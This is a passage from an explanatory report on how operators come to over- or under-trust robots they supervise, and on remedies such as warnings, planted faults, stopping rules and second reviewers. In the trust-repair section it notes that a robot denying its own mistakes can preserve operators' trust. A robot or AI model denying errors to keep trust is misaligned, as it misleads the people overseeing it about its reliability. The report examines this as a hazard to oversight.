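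Researchers can't tell from the criterion alone why she is reluctant to stop the appealing robot. In this example, she stops the plain robot once the evidence is about 2.0 times as likely to come from a faulty run as from a normal one, and the appealing robot once it is about 4.6 times as likely. If one run in ten is faulty, she stops the plain robot when the probability of a fault reaches 18% and the appealing one when it reaches 34%, so sympathy may have raised her threshold. But she would behave identically if her threshold had stayed at 18% and she wrongly believed that only about 4.5% of the appealing robot's runs were faulty. To distinguish sympathy from overtrust, researchers also have to ask her, before she decides, how likely she thinks a fault is.

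An experiment needs about 93 planted faults per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50% in the share of faults that operators stop, even if every run is independent. If one run in ten contains a fault, that means about 930 runs per robot.

Questionnaires are easier to use but can get the direction of an effect wrong. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that people playing a game trusted a robot more with a modern synthetic voice than with its default voice, but said the opposite in questionnaires.

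### Showing reliability and uncertainty

The simplest way to correct an operator's beliefs about a machine is to show her how reliable it is. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the photograph themselves. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability, which was 90% for the first six checkpoints and fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began.

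People who examined the photographs themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time, so they had good reason to stop relying on the drone. Most people who had only the indicator kept relying on it anyway. They made 15% of inspections by eye in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that was not statistically significant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people saw the indicator change but did not work out what it meant for their choice, and that they might have worked it out in a longer experiment.

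*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* describes a driving experiment with better results. People who were given information about the automation's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks, yet took over control faster. The same kind of information would help an operator with three floors to watch, since she could look away from the robot when it was on bare floor and attend to it when it reached a rug.

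The machine's confidence estimates also have to be accurate, and standard methods often make them too high. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an image classifier that were both right 80% of the time. One used the standard measure of confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen label. The other used a second neural network trained to predict when the label would be wrong. Both requested help when their confidence was low. People reported about 40% more trust in the version with the second network, and human-machine teams performed about 5% better with it.

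Operators can be justified in trusting a machine more when it flags doubtful results, even if it is no more accurate. Suppose the cleaning robot cleans 90 of 100 rooms properly and flags 15 rooms as doubtful, including eight of its ten failures. Only two of the other 85 rooms were not properly cleaned, so the operator can expect about 98% of the unflagged rooms to be clean. Warmsley and colleagues' result is preliminary, though, because each of their two rounds had only eight participants and the classifier was not a robot.

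### Prompts at the moment of reliance

Since a constant display did so little, Okamura and Yamada also tried warning people only when their behaviour suggested overtrust. Their rule compared the machine's probability of doing a task correctly with the person's. If the person was more likely to succeed but chose the machine anyway, the software recorded overtrust. It warned people who did this at a checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

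The four warnings tested were a red triangle, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, and the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The indicator stayed on the screen for everyone.

| Warning | People | Inspected by eye, good weather | Inspected by eye, storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
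| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Only the written message significantly increased inspections by eye compared with no warning. It also raised d′ from 0.38 to 0.92, but d′ here measures how well the person and drone together detect potholes. People could improve it by using their own eyes more, without getting better at recognising the drone's mistakes. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment lost 78 of its 194 participants because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time. This loss may have made the remaining groups less comparable.

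The cartoon eyes are the most interesting failure because they resemble the expressive faces that designers put on robots. At the last checkpoint analysed, 63% of people who saw the eyes still triggered the warning, compared with 7% of those who saw the written message. The eyes indicated a problem with the drone, while the message referred to the person's own choice.

People may also have been deferring to the warnings. These never appeared when the drone was more reliable than they were, so obeying them was always sensible. A better test would include some mistaken warnings. If people obeyed those just as readily, the warnings would have shifted their overtrust from the drone to the software monitoring it.

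Designing a prompt for the cleaning robot would be harder, because someone has to estimate how well both the robot and the operator judge each kind of room. If the estimates are poor, she will get needless warnings and may start to ignore them. But Warmsley and colleagues note that monitoring a constant display can add to people's workload, which is part of the case for occasional prompts.

### Practising on failures

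Operators could learn where a robot fails before they supervise it alone. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) calls this onboarding and proposes that a new user's first sessions deliberately cover the robot's limits. At present, drivers of partly automated cars tend to learn what the car can't do when it fails during their first few drives.

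The cleaning robot's operator might watch it try several rugs and bare floors, because seeing only failures would teach her to expect too many. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which newcomers tended to trust an automated aid too much, while experienced users trusted it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this distrust. An operator who has watched the robot miss a rug should therefore also see how many bare floors it cleaned, and preferably how often human cleaners miss something.

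The effects of training fade if real faults are rare. Airports counter this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the image was a test. Experiments show why this is useful. In one from 2005, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later attributed such misses mainly to a shift in criterion, with little loss of sensitivity, meaning that people could still recognise the targets but had become reluctant to report them, much like the operator with the appealing robot.

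Planted faults might similarly keep a robot operator's criterion from drifting. Unlike a talk about automation bias, they would also give her practice at pressing the button. But no published study appears to have tested them as regular practice for people who supervise robots.

If a manager plants 20 faults in every 1,000 runs and one real fault also occurs, about 95% of the faults the operator sees are tests. She may treat the real fault as another test, so she should have to respond to every fault in the same way and learn only afterwards which were planted. She may also stop more normal runs, since faults now seem common. Planted faults in a physical machine have physical effects, so a manager can safely make a robot skip a rug but not leak water into the floor below.

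### Repairing trust and lowering it deliberately

Much research on robots' mistakes is about regaining trust. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust repair, which raises trust that is too low, from trust dampening, which lowers trust that is too high. A robot might try to repair trust by apologising, explaining or promising to improve. It might dampen trust by warning that it could fail, admitting low confidence or asking for help. Dampening is useful after a lucky success or a mistake that nobody noticed.

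Repairing trust improves calibration only if trust has fallen below the robot's actual reliability. De Visser and colleagues' list of possible repair methods includes blaming others and denying that any error occurred, and either could raise trust in a machine that doesn't deserve it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that a long explanation worked best for restoring low trust, but denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure. If the cleaning robot denied having missed a rug and its operator believed it, she would keep sending it into rooms with rugs.

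Attempts to repair people's trust in a robot do not work very well. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, all of which compared repair with doing nothing. Apologies and explanations did best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After the third mistake, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in their eyes (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023).

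More recent experiments suggest that trust repair depends on the details of the failure and the repair. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation worked best after repeated violations. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports that explaining a failure as an error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice repaired only perceived ability. People responded the same way to human and robot partners, as the media equation predicts.

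An experiment with a robot dog shows that an apology can change people's feelings more than their view of the robot's competence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) had 30 students work with the robot on two tasks, fetching foam bricks and counting them. In each task, the robot succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

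| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Every group received an apology, so trust might have recovered anyway as the shock of the failure wore off. Even if the apology did cause the recovery, it gave the students no new evidence that the robot could fetch or count. In the fetching task, their ratings of the robot's warmth ended higher than before they met it, while their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. An operator might similarly like a robot more after a failure that should have worried her.

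The students' decisions depended more on how many times the robot had failed. After one failure, 90% would have given it another chance at a similar task, but after two, only 63% would. Some said that a noisy construction site was the wrong place for an apology and that they would rather the robot corrected the mistake. Naderi and colleagues recommend showing evidence, such as a photograph of the bricks, so that a worker can check the count. This is better for calibration than an apology because the photograph supports the robot's count only if the count is right.

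There is less evidence on dampening. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) found that a robot's statements about its limitations had no significant effect on trust ratings from 364 people, though they did get the robot more help. So a robot that says it struggles with rugs might get its operator to lift the rugs without making her more likely to check the floor afterwards.

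Dampening can also lower trust too much. In de Visser and colleagues' model, a robot's warning of a failure that doesn't happen is a false alarm. One false alarm may usefully prompt the operator to check, but repeated ones could lead her to distrust a good robot.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A building manager could require the operator to inspect a room and record whether it is clean before she can open the robot's log. Because she records her own judgement first, she can't simply adopt the robot's. The two records also show how often she and the robot disagree, and a third person can check some of the rooms they disagreed about to see who was right.

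Research on software that gives advice offers some support for this method. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people overrelied on an AI less when the design made them think before accepting its suggestion, for example by asking for their own decision first, than when it just showed explanations. But people liked the most effective designs least. Participants made their decisions on a screen, and a similar test with robots would have to include the time it takes to walk to the room.

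Judging first suits work that an operator can inspect before the robot starts or after it finishes. It doesn't help when a car is about to hit someone, because there is no time to compare her answer with the robot's. It also doesn't stop sympathy for the robot from affecting what she does. She could record that the robot is stuck and needs to be stopped, confirm this in its log, and still give it another five minutes because she feels sorry for it.

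### Names, faces and appearance

Robot makers could leave out a friendly presentation if it makes operators reluctant to stop the robot. In a 2015 experiment cited by Riddoch and Cross, Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to hit a small, insect-like robotic toy with a mallet. They gave the robot a name and a backstory for some participants. The story strengthened the link between participants' empathic concern and their hesitation to hit the robot.

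The experiment measured how long people took to strike a toy, not whether they noticed its faults or stopped it in time. Still, it suggests that a simple precaution is to avoid giving names and life stories to machines that someone may have to switch off quickly. A company can't stop people from inventing their own, as the Roomba owners and bomb-disposal technicians did.

A robot's looks also affect what people expect of it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do". His example is the Roomba, a flat disc with a handle. It looks as though it can clean a floor and be picked up, which it can, but not as though it can climb stairs or wash windows. The Packbot, a military robot from the same company, can climb over rubble, as its tank-like tracks suggest.

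Brooks worries mainly that disappointed customers won't buy another robot. For oversight, the greater danger comes earlier, while the operator still believes what the robot's appearance suggests. If the cleaning robot had large eyes, she might assume it could see a spill from across the room, even though its only liquid sensor was underneath.

Some companies have made their machines look less human. Axios' 2018 article *Robot designers are bowing to their bots' botness* describes driverless vans that the start-up Drive.ai painted fluorescent orange so that people would treat them with caution. Panels on the outside showed pedestrians messages such as "Waiting for you". Another company, Veo Robotics, gave factory workers a monitor showing what a robot perceived around it. The article reports no measurements of whether either design changed people's behaviour.

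Pagliarani and colleagues develop a similar idea in their October 2026 framework. They argue that a robot is trustworthy only if it keeps physical risk within limits, people can anticipate what it will do, and their beliefs about its abilities are accurate. They call the third condition perceptual alignment. They worry that makers of home robots now use soft materials, expressive faces and polished videos to win trust before anyone has seen what the robot can do. A robot with a soft body can still press too hard if its motors are strong enough.

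One proposed measure of perceptual alignment is what users think a robot can do minus its tested ability. If an operator expects a cleaning robot to get 90% of rugs right and it gets 70% right, the difference is +20 points. The proposal is to report overestimates and underestimates separately, because if half the operators were 20 points too high and half were 20 points too low, the average error would be zero although nobody was calibrated. The proposal also includes comparing these estimates with how often people override or avoid the robot.

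Pagliarani and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it as a whole. They say that meta-analyses increasingly link trust to a robot's form and personality rather than to its measured performance. However, the 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that trust was most strongly associated with performance. Both could be right if people judge a robot by its looks until they have seen it work. A plain appearance would then help most in the first few shifts.

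Making a robot plainer also has drawbacks. An expressive robot may be easier to approach, and its movements can show where it is going. A designer could keep useful signals, such as a light on the side the robot is about to turn towards, and leave out emotional expressions such as a sad face.

### Stopping rules, second reviewers and rotation

A stopping rule specifies in advance when the operator must stop the robot. For example, she might have to stop it whenever its wheels turn for 30 seconds without moving it. She still has to notice when this happens, but she no longer has to weigh the lost time against the risk while watching the robot try to move.

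Suppose 1% of runs have a leak, a stop costs 20 and an uncorrected leak costs 2,000. The wheels spin in 60% of runs with a leak and 20% of runs without one. Over 1,000 runs, a rule to stop the robot whenever its wheels spin would stop it 204 times and catch six leaks. About 97% of those stops would be needless, but the rule would still be worthwhile because the stops would cost 4,080 in total and prevent 12,000 in damage. A sympathetic operator who waits for a 4% chance of a leak would never stop the robot for spinning wheels, which indicate a chance of only about 3%. The rule will feel wrong to her almost every time she follows it, and she will probably abandon it if nobody explains the arithmetic, so whoever writes the rule should do so.

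The switch-off experiments provide some indirect support for fixed rules, since a clear order seemed to influence people more than a robot's plea did. But nobody appears to have compared fixed rules with free judgement among people who supervise robots for a living.

Naderi and colleagues propose switching a robot that fails twice in a row to a mode where a person confirms its work. They didn't test this rule, but we can calculate how it would perform for the cleaning robot. If the robot gets 90% of rooms right and failures are independent, it will fail twice in a row in about 8% of ten-room shifts. If a worn brush reduces its reliability to 70%, this will happen in about half of shifts. The rule would raise few false alarms but would miss the worn brush in about half of shifts, so it should not be the only safeguard.

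Someone also has to be able to carry out the rule. Brooks describes driverless cars that stopped at the scene of a fire, sometimes on top of the hoses, and firefighters could not move them or communicate with them. He also holds that if a customer feels the need to press a robot's stop button, the robot's builders have failed. That standard is demanding for engineers, but it would be a bad one to pass on to operators, who might hesitate to press the button if doing so makes a colleague look incompetent.

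A second reviewer can catch what the operator misses. If two people each stop 70% of faulty runs and 10% of normal ones, and either can stop the robot, together they stop 91% of faulty runs and 19% of normal ones. These figures assume their errors are independent. If both have grown fond of the robot, or if one can see that the other has let it continue, they will tend to miss the same faults. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking too. The second reviewer should judge separately, and preferably be someone who doesn't work near the robot.

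Rotating operators between machines gives them less time to grow attached to any one machine, and switching tasks may also make monitoring less tedious. But the bomb-disposal technicians knew their robots' faults in detail because they had used them for months. Rotating a building's staff every week could keep them from gaining such knowledge, unless operators write down what they learn. Neither rotation nor the use of second reviewers has been tested for its effect on people's judgement of robots.

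### Matching the remedy to the bias

The first remedy to try depends on the operator's estimate of the risk. If her estimate is too low, she needs better information. If it is right and she still doesn't act, more information is unlikely to help. Her manager should then try a stopping rule or a reviewer with no attachment to the robot, and should also check whether a bonus or a long form is deterring her.

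| Method | Problem it suits | Evidence with robots | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability display | Overtrust or distrust | Little effect with a simulated drone | Workload |
| Prompts | Overtrust | Written message worked with a simulated drone | False alarms |
| Planted faults | Inattention, reluctance to report | None as regular practice | More needless stops |
| Trust repair | Distrust | Many experiments, small average effect | Unearned trust |
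| Stated limitations | Overtrust | No significant effect on trust ratings | Distrust of a good robot |
| Judging first | Deference | None; some support from software | Time |
| Plain name and appearance | Sympathy, inflated expectations | Longer hesitation with a toy that had a story | Less approachable robots |
| Stopping rule | Sympathy | Indirect, from switch-off experiments | Needless stops |
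| Second reviewer | Missed faults | None | Staff time, needless stops |
| Rotation | Attachment, boredom | None | Lost knowledge of the robot |

The entries for evidence are short partly because there is little research on what happens when people trust robots too much, as *Overtrusting robots* points out. Most experiments with physical robots have tried to raise trust after a failure, while the strongest result on lowering reliance comes from an experiment with a drone simulated on a screen.

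The wrong remedy can make an operator's trust less accurate. An operator who already distrusts a good robot will stop it even more often if her manager adds warnings and planted faults. She needs to see the robot's successes as well as its failures, and how its performance compares with her own.
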